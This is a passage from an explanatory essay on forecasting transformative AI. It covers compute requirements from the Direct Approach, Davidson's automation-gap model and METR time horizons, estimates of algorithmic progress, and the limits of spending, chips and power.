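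To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of nine to one, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 on this scale. One time in ten she will reach that confidence in the wrong answer, so her average evidence when she stops is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76. Dividing this by the KL divergence gives the average number of tokens she has to read. She would need about 18 tokens for a model with a divergence of 0.1 and about 1,760 for one with a divergence of 0.001.

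Real judges are slower, because nobody knows these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person picks up a constant fraction of the available evidence, and they call the inverse of that fraction the slowdown, s. The number of tokens a human judge needs, k, is then:

k ≈ 1.76 × s / KL

In one example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a chess program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end before then, so the program probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster.

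### A paper's worth of text

Epoch set k by the length of a scientific paper, on the view that AI whose scientific work nobody can tell from the real thing is likely to be transformative. The average paper had 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words a page and about three quarters of a word per token, that makes 5,600 tokens. Epoch's median for the slowdown is 53. The compute then follows:

- KL divergence the model can have: 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017
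- cheapest model that gets there: N ≈ 3.6 × 10^13 parameters and D ≈ 4.2 × 10^16 tokens
- compute: 6ND ≈ 9 × 10^30 FLOP

So the requirement is about 10^31 FLOP. For comparison, Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built using its results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation assumes that the formula will hold for another seven orders of magnitude of compute and that developers can find 30,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

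The result is extremely sensitive to k. Loss falls so slowly with compute that cutting the KL divergence to a tenth takes about three million times as much compute. The requirement would rise to about 3 × 10^37 FLOP if the text were ten times as long (56,000 tokens) or if the judge were ten times as sharp. Epoch's distribution for k comes from a poll of its own staff, and 80% of it lies between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The requirement changes by 13 orders of magnitude across that range. Using the middle of the range, about 21,000 tokens, instead of 5,600 raises the requirement to 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

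The requirement also depends on the fitted exponents, and Epoch gives each of them a standard deviation of 0.05. If both were 0.05 lower while A and B stayed the same, the requirement for 5,600 tokens would be 8 × 10^36 instead of 10^31. This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because a curve with lower exponents would need different values of A and B to fit the models that Hoffmann's team trained. Still, a law that fits existing models well can be off by several orders of magnitude when extrapolated to TAI.

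Barnett and Besiroglu argue that experiments could narrow the range. To estimate the slowdown, they would show volunteers a text one word at a time, ask them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, and reward them for being both quick and well calibrated. They could then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number the ideal judge would need. Epoch called the slowdown perhaps its most subjective parameter, because there was no reliable data of this sort.

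### Why the estimate is an upper bound

A model can do a task very well without imitating people. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Likewise, a model can do useful research without reproducing scientists' favourite phrases or matching how often they write mediocre papers. Developers may also find a way to teach reasoning that takes less compute than imitating text. The compute at which imitation succeeds should therefore be more than enough for competence, so Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound. They call it soft because it depends on the scaling law and on the chosen values of k and s.

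Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if current kinds of models remain the dominant approach. To get a central estimate, it moved every value closer to 10^25 FLOP, reducing the distance in orders of magnitude to five sevenths of what it was. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30, and the 10^31 for a scientific paper became about 2 × 10^29. Epoch chose the size of this correction by judging how loose the bound is.

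### From convincing text to transformative AI

The scaling law doesn't predict economic effects, so getting from a loss to TAI requires two assumptions, neither of which is based on data. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", as Alan Turing did when he proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for people in conversation. Epoch then assumes that competence at writing papers would be transformative.

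The assumption that indistinguishability implies competence is plausible for computer programs. If a model writes long, original programs that resemble real ones in every relevant respect, including whether they run, it can program. The assumption is weaker for experimental science. Suppose a paper reports that a new compound melts at 140 degrees. A model can invent a melting point without running the experiment, and if it invents each value as often as chemists would have measured it, even the ideal judge can't tell that it was invented. The text would be indistinguishable from a real paper, but a chemist who relied on it would be misled. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge tools and unlimited time, but a judge who repeats the experiment uses evidence beyond the probabilities of tokens, so the formula for k no longer applies.

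Hoffmann's models also learned from internet text, which differs from the text that matters for the forecast. The loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a paper are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. The few that depend on a difficult inference may contribute very little to the average, so a model could have a low loss and still get many of them wrong. The formula cannot separate errors on easy tokens from errors on difficult ones.

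Barnett and Besiroglu said that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. One test they suggested was to apply it to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with the compute it took to master each game. This would give some idea of what k should be and how loose the bound is.

### The gap between partial and full automation

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can perform, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to perform a task only if organisations would profit from adopting it and could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson forecasts when AI will be able to perform all of these tasks, a somewhat higher bar than Cotra's TAI.

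Davidson's best guess is that automating 100% of tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. He also estimates the *effective FLOP gap*, the ratio between the effective compute needed for 100% of tasks and for 20%. His central value is four orders of magnitude, so 20% automation would take 10^32 FLOP. The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. Davidson calculates that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since workers earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion.

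The 10^36 figure is still a biological estimate. Davidson took Cotra's distribution, raised it by one order of magnitude because of the higher bar, and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. He uses existing AI systems mainly to estimate the gap, and even there he combines them with evidence about brains.

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson used the difference in their abilities to try to judge how many such improvements separate 20% automation from 100%. He guessed two, or about five orders of magnitude more compute. Extrapolations of language models' benchmark scores suggested that future models would solve some tests with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and he expected real jobs to vary more than tests.

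Evidence from human brains suggests a narrower gap. In people, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. If this relationship is extrapolated "heroically", as Davidson puts it, a tenfold increase in size would add about 120 points, which seems enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. A model ten times as large might take 100 times the compute to train, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But this ignores that AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. If the last tasks require training with horizons of a month and the first ones only ten seconds, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. The difficulty of reorganising jobs around an AI that can do only part of them points to a smaller gap, because businesses may not use it much until it can do nearly everything.

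Davidson weighs these considerations informally and thinks that anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

### How partial automation speeds up research

The gap matters because AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the remaining progress. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in AI research. People can now concentrate on the other half, which doubles the human effort on each of those tasks, and if AI keeps up on its half, output doubles. AI workers soon far outnumber human ones, which increases output further until the tasks that only people can do limit it.

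If AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's formulas put the gain between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. The higher figure assumes unlimited AI labour and relies on his own guess about how much the tasks left to humans slow down the rest. At 20% automation the gain is between 1.25 and 1.95, at 50% between 2 and 8, and at 75% between 4 and 64. Faster research then improves algorithms and chips. This increases the effective compute of the next training run, so AI can take over more tasks. The full model limits this feedback by including equipment and the computing power researchers need for experiments, neither of which extra AI workers can replace.

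In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research and about five if it does. If full automation requires 10^36 FLOP either way, a wider gap makes it arrive sooner, because AI starts to speed up research earlier when 20% automation takes only 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32.

Davidson's simulation, which samples the inputs instead of fixing them at his best guesses, gives a median date of 2043 for full automation. When he replaces the compute requirement he took from biology with a distribution whose median is about 10^31, the median date moves to 2033. The forecast therefore still depends a good deal on the compute requirement, even though the model includes economic factors.

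Davidson also points out that developers can use less compute for training if they let the finished model think for longer. OpenAI found that having a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and selecting the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson expects that by the time anybody can afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting AI. Using some of that power for longer thinking might reduce the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to state a single requirement.

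GATE shares the biological requirement and the feedback from partial automation with Davidson's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that both models continue past full automation, but that their modellers don't claim to describe that period well.

### Working back from what AI can already do

Davidson uses current AI performance to rule out extreme cases in his simulation, discarding combinations of inputs that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. A low requirement with a very wide gap would imply this, so discarding these cases lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. He leaves the distribution for the requirement unchanged because Cotra had already adjusted it for the absence of TAI, and he didn't want to count the same evidence twice.

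A forecaster can also calculate the requirement itself from current performance, using Davidson's gap and estimates of the effective compute behind current systems and the share of tasks they can automate. At the end of 2024, for example, Meta's largest open model was Llama 3.1, which took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2022, that was equivalent to about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. The best closed models, such as OpenAI's o1, probably took around 10^27 effective FLOP, although the only public clue to their size was the price of using them.

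Suppose that these systems could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's central settings put two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20% automation. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5% lies about three tenths of the way from 1% to 20%, so there are 1.4 orders of magnitude to go before 20% and four more before 100%:

10^27 × 10^1.4 × 10^4 ≈ 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP

This is nearly four orders of magnitude below 10^36. The 2 × 10^32 is for the algorithms of 2022, though, and at threefold a year it would be about 2 × 10^33 with those of 2020. Different assumptions about the share and the gap give these requirements:

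| Share of AI research tasks automated in 2024 | Gap of 2 orders of magnitude | Gap of 4 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^31 | 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 2.5% | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^34 |
| 10% | 3 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^33 |

With Davidson's original numbers, even 1% automation would take 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times more than the systems of 2024 had. Somebody who believes that those systems could already do 2.5% of AI research has to lower the requirement, widen the gap, or both. A gap of 7.6 orders of magnitude would fit the observation with the requirement still at 10^36, and Davidson considers gaps of up to eight plausible. One observation can't determine two unknowns, so the lower requirement follows only if the gap stays near its central value.

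The 2.5% is also a guess. METR's tests of research engineering in November 2024 found that the best models scored about as well as human experts who had spent roughly four hours on the same problems. This result doesn't measure what share of a researcher's work, weighted by value, AI could take over. Davidson says that the share of tasks is hard to measure in practice. The compute requirement depends less on this share than on the gap. Raising the share from 1% to 10% changes the requirement by one and a half orders of magnitude, whereas every order of magnitude in the gap changes it by a full one.

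### What a time horizon measures

The AI Futures Model relies on METR's time horizon, which is easier to measure than a share of tasks. METR collects tasks, mainly in software, records how long skilled people take to complete them, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system usually succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the system's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

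A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself might finish them in ten minutes. The tasks are mostly self-contained and come with a way of checking the result, so a two-hour horizon does not necessarily mean that the system can replace a person for two hours of an ordinary working day.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's builders, describes the trend in time horizons as the best single source of evidence but says he is nervous about relying on it so much. As he understands METR's method, the people who set the times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which makes the long tasks look shorter than they would for an average professional. A system's measured horizon can also go down when it gets better at some of the tasks, because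 the improvement can make the fitted curve steeper and move the point where it crosses 50%. Kokotajlo guesses that neither problem matters much in practice. He was more worried about cost, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and time. In December 2025 he feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027.

### From time horizons to effective compute

METR's graph plots horizons against release dates, but the AI Futures Model plots them against effective compute. It simulates how the effective compute of the leading AI project has grown with only people doing the research, and uses the result to replace each release date with an amount of effective compute. It then extends the trend to the horizon it assumes an *Automated Coder* would need. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.

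To illustrate the conversion with invented round numbers, suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and the best system now has a horizon of four hours. Each doubling then takes a third of an order of magnitude more effective compute. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 5.4 doublings away, so reaching it takes 1.8 orders of magnitude. A hundred years of work is about 200,000 hours, or 15.6 doublings away, so reaching it takes 5.2 orders of magnitude. The builders' own central curve bends upward rather than keeping this constant rate, because they reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

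*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects horizons to compute more directly, by comparing OpenAI's total research compute with the horizons of its AI systems from 2018 to 2025. It finds that both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, though the compute figures rely on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how busy they were and what they cost. In the model built on this comparison, compute growth causes horizon growth, so slower compute growth leads to proportionally slower horizon growth. The parallel growth is weak evidence for this causal link by itself, because spending, staff and training data also rose over those years.

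After setting the requirement, the builders of the AI Futures Model add a second curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. This curve reaches 100% at the requirement, and they choose its shape to also match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. Partial automation then feeds back into research, much as in Davidson's model. The forecast of when the Automated Coder arrives uses the time horizon only to set the requirement, so any other estimate of the requirement, including Cotra's, could replace it.

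### How long a horizon is long enough

METR's data cannot show what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years, and Lifland's estimate is about 130 years. Nobody has timed a person on a task that long, so the figure comes from extrapolating a curve and does not correspond directly to an amount of work. One reason to set it so high is that coding at an AI company is messier than METR's tasks, so an AI might need a horizon on the tests far longer than any task it will do on the job. In the invented example above, requiring a century instead of a month raises the requirement by 3.4 orders of magnitude.

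In the December 2025 version, the target is an Automated Coder. A leading AI project that got one today and dismissed all its human coders would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The Automated Coder may use no more than 5% of the project's compute. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

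An Automated Coder is not necessarily transformative in Cotra's sense. The model has a separate stage for *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and translating research taste into general abilities requires further assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls that translation "very rough". The METR data therefore help predict an earlier milestone than the one the Direct Approach and Davidson's model are meant to predict.

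The builders' revisions show how much their assumptions matter compared with the data. Their December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. Most of the change came from how they modelled the effect of AI on research. The old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. The builders say that these modelling changes moved their forecasts more than all the new evidence did. Three months after the December model, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because they switched to a newer version of METR's horizon measurements.

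METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much of this complexity is necessary. Its model has far fewer parts than the AI Futures Model but reaches similar conclusions. The two main uncertainties it identifies are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. If that share rises more slowly with effective compute than METR assumes, the forecast date of 99% automation is delayed more than by almost any other change in the inputs.

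Better evidence on this relationship would have to come from real work. Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, if somebody had run a good study every six months for several years. He thought it easier to guess what would happen if AI made every engineer ten times as productive than to interpret a particular time horizon. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update on uplift and revenue. Its forecast dates were only slightly earlier than before, but the model's builders were somewhat more confident in them because they thought both the model and the evidence had improved.

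## Projecting how much compute will be available

Supply is easier to measure than the requirement, at least for physical computation. AI companies rarely publish how many FLOP a training run took, but outsiders can often estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold), doubling about every five months. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

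Splitting that line into factors, rather than extending it as a whole, helps because money, chips and training time will run into different limits. When Epoch AI projected the compute of future models, it treated investment in the largest training run and the price-performance of hardware as separate inputs. Its median scenario continued recent trends, and an aggressive and a conservative scenario covered the plausible extremes. Algorithmic progress adds to the gains from compute and is much harder to measure.

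### Spending, chips and training time

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by using developers' disclosures and credible press reports to find out which chips the run used, how many, and for how long. It then adds the cost of electricity to a share of the cost of the chips. It did this for 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and found that the cost grew 2.4-fold a year. Those data end in 2024. *The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, uses Epoch's database to track the most expensive run to date. By July 2026, that run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's had in 2023, so the record roughly doubled every year. Growth in spending may have slowed a little, but this is hard to tell because the record depends on a few models whose costs are estimates.

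The number of FLOP a dollar buys depends on the speed and price of chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, quotes Epoch's figure of a 30% improvement per year. At that rate, FLOP per dollar doubles about every 2.6 years.

A cluster performs more FLOP the longer it runs. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and a run uses 40% of that speed for 100 days, the total is 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The length of the run is a separate factor in the projection if "spending" means the price of buying the cluster, because a longer run gets more computation from the same money. If spending means the cost of the chips' time, as in the 2.4-fold trend, a run that lasts twice as long already costs twice as much, so a separate factor would count the length twice.

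Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts earlier has to use older chips and algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^r each year and that the developer can't change either once the run has started. A run of L years that has to finish on a given date then achieves effective compute proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r. If chips improve by 30% a year and algorithms improve threefold, the best length is about nine months. If algorithms improve tenfold, it is less than five months.

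Growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar should together explain the growth in training compute, but 2.4 × 1.3 is only 3.1, well short of the observed fivefold growth a year. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of ten. The estimates cover different years and different sets of models. Developers have also got more out of each chip by using lower-precision numbers, and a trend in price-performance may not fully count that gain. The fivefold trend is probably the better guide to the next year or two, since it comes from the training runs themselves, while the separate factors are more useful for working out when that trend has to end.

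### A fixed target

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute it took in different years to reach the same level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that started the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. When they retrained AlexNet, its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each reached the same accuracy, and calculated the compute used by multiplying the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures processed.

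By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half as many FLOP. The compute needed for this accuracy halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction each year.

Even such a simple measurement depends on the details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target matters even more. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, algorithms seem unimportant if the target is easy, because early networks could have reached it with somewhat more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the progress if the target is hard, because early networks might have needed an implausibly large amount. Hernandez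 and Brown also found faster progress in translation, Go and Dota 2 than in image classification.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach used a rate of progress from computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval of roughly 1.8- to 6-fold. Epoch then applied an uncertain multiplier, because progress toward transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in computer vision.

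### A growth rate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Instead of choosing one target, they modified Hoffmann's scaling law so that every parameter and every token of training data counts for more each year:

L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

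Here t is the number of years since a base year, and n and d are the rates at which parameter efficiency and data efficiency grow. The model omits the irreducible loss E, which the data couldn't determine well. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at a rate of n + d when the number of FLOP is constant.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tests about 90 versions of its formula by checking how well each predicts models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to three. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, though the paper notes that a gain that large is never observed between models in its data.

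The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. In a review for Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the people behind the 2024 estimate calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the 95% interval for the annual reduction widens to 1.5- to 64-fold. Developers also introduced better methods while they were scaling up, so the two effects are hard to separate with a regression.

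### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements to see where efficiency gains came from. Most changes, such as a better optimiser or a different way of encoding word positions, cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a factor of 21.7, which overstates their combined effect.

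This is a long way from 22,000-fold. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated the two curves to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and combined the result with estimates for other changes:

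- from LSTMs to early transformers: 352-fold
- from there to Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data: 3.7-fold
- all other improvements: 2.6-fold

The product is about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefit depends on the size of the run. (Summaries such as MIT FutureTech's give 91%, from an earlier version of the paper that extrapolated to larger runs.)

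If this is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm is used for comparison. Suppose researchers invent nothing after the transformer but keep training bigger ones. Each new model will beat an LSTM by a wider margin than the last, so a comparison with LSTMs will show continuing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for a series of ever larger modern transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

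This is a problem for forecasts that use effective compute, because they multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor that they assume grows independently of it. If the factor depends on physical compute, a slowdown in chips or spending also slows measured algorithmic progress. The gain from replacing LSTMs is also a poor guide to the next decade, because that switch won't happen again.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure comes from extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It is sensitive to how steeply the LSTMs improve with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning at every size might have improved the LSTMs' results. Still, their experiments suggest that forecasters need to justify any assumption that efficiency gains are the same at every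 scale.

### Better data

Some of the measured progress may have little to do with algorithms. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to the term "algorithmic progress" because forecasters apply it to whatever growth compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much of the progress comes from better training text. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

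Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the newest design trained on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 design trained on 2019 data. That is 1.57-fold a year, half the usual estimate. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to benefit from some improvements, and they didn't test synthetic data or material written by paid experts. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, in which case better data would matter less for frontier models than it did in their experiment.

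A comparison of costs gives a similar rate. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat can now train a model for $73 that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about sixfold of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold saving over seven years works out to 1.9-fold a year. The largest part of the 100-fold saving, eightfold, comes from better data, according to the essay's admittedly rough breakdown.

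The same essay warns that people may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the share of their speed the company can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, they may reasonably call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who tracks the company's physical compute has already counted it.

### Catching up with the frontier

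Benchmarks are closer than prediction loss to the abilities that a forecast of transformative AI is about, but models reach the top score on most of them within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. They then related capability to training compute F:

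C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained in the same way. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so making up for a year without better methods would take e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute.

The result is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. It is fourfold a year using only Llama 2, where k is 0.20, and 20-fold using only Llama 3.1, where k is 0.12. Nobody knows why the Llama 3.1 generation is different. With statistical error included, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of ninefold. All these figures assume that better methods leave k unchanged. Gundlach's experiments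 call that assumption into question, and Ho, Denain and colleagues didn't have enough data to test it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, has published even higher estimates. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly later models match a capability with less compute. He used the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold a year. The average, using weights Scher chose, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Rates for individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines are based on only two models. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold rate for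 the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

A commenter on Scher's post suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The commenter accepted this but still considered the method unreliable because it gives such different answers for different scores. However, the commenter forecast a 13-fold reduction over the next year for one capability level, which Scher also thought quite likely.

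Catching up can take much less compute than advancing the frontier, because a follower can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no better model to train on. In an early example described in Epoch AI's review, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

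| Estimate | What it compares | Better data counted? | Post-training counted? | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers at a fixed accuracy | no | no | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | prediction loss of language models | yes | no | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | transformers against LSTMs, extrapolated from small runs | no | no | 2.1-fold |
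| Patel and Han | public designs and text collections in small runs | yes | no | 1.6-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | benchmark results of frontier models | yes | partly | 6-fold |
| Scher | later models that match an earlier score | yes, with distillation | partly | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. The low estimates come from prediction loss or small training runs and leave out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver. The high estimates come from benchmark scores, which also improve when developers tune their models to the tests. The reviewer at Epoch AI guesses about tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is much faster than Cotra assumed in 2020.

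The best rate depends on how the forecaster set the requirement. The Direct Approach derives its requirement from prediction loss, so a pre-training rate of two- or threefold fits it better than a rate based on benchmarks. If the requirement comes from time horizons, the rate has to include post-training, which helped produce those time horizons. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting when smaller companies can afford a given capability, but it is too high for the largest training run.

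### When one figure for compute is not enough

Since late 2024, post-training has involved more and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Models trained this way can reason at length before they answer, which takes inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out half a year earlier, but it probably used less training compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute. According to Epoch AI, it was about a fifth of Grok 4's, which makes it roughly 10^26 FLOP. A commenter on Scher's post puts GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier.

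Effective compute can accommodate this only by crediting the entire improvement to efficiency, which implies absurd growth rates if taken literally. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

Inference compute causes a further difficulty. Another commenter on Scher's post points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 41 on the Intelligence Index when it answers directly and 50 when it reasons first. Training compute can't explain the difference, because both scores come from the same model.

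Forecasters can convert the newer kinds of compute into an equivalent amount of pre-training. The Epoch AI review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. But nobody knows whether this was a single jump or the start of a trend, and the conversion rate will differ for tasks that are harder to check than mathematics. The only annual rate for post-training in the review is an informal figure of threefold, which Anthropic published without explaining its reasoning. Developers reveal too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to calculate a better rate.

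The alternative is to project training and inference compute separately. The requirement would then be a set of combinations of the two, with less training compute needed when more is available for inference, as in Davidson's model. Supply would need a separate curve for each, because inference compute grows at its own rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown only 2.6-fold.

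### Limits on money, chips and power

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for decades, so forecasters assume that growth slows at some point. The most common limit is money. If the largest run costs $500 million and the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $1 trillion, about 1% of world output, in less than nine years. Once spending reaches a cap like Epoch's, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and further growth in compute has to come almost entirely from better chips and algorithms.

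Chip production could become a constraint sooner. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run's compute grows fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI computing power doubles every year. If that share starts at 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years, leaving nothing for other companies or for serving customers.

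Power also matters, as a rough calculation shows. Performing Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, together they draw around 200 megawatts. If training compute grew fivefold a year for four more years, a 100-day run on the same chips would need 125 gigawatts, the output of more than a hundred large nuclear reactors. Chips that did three times as much computation per watt would still need about 40 gigawatts.

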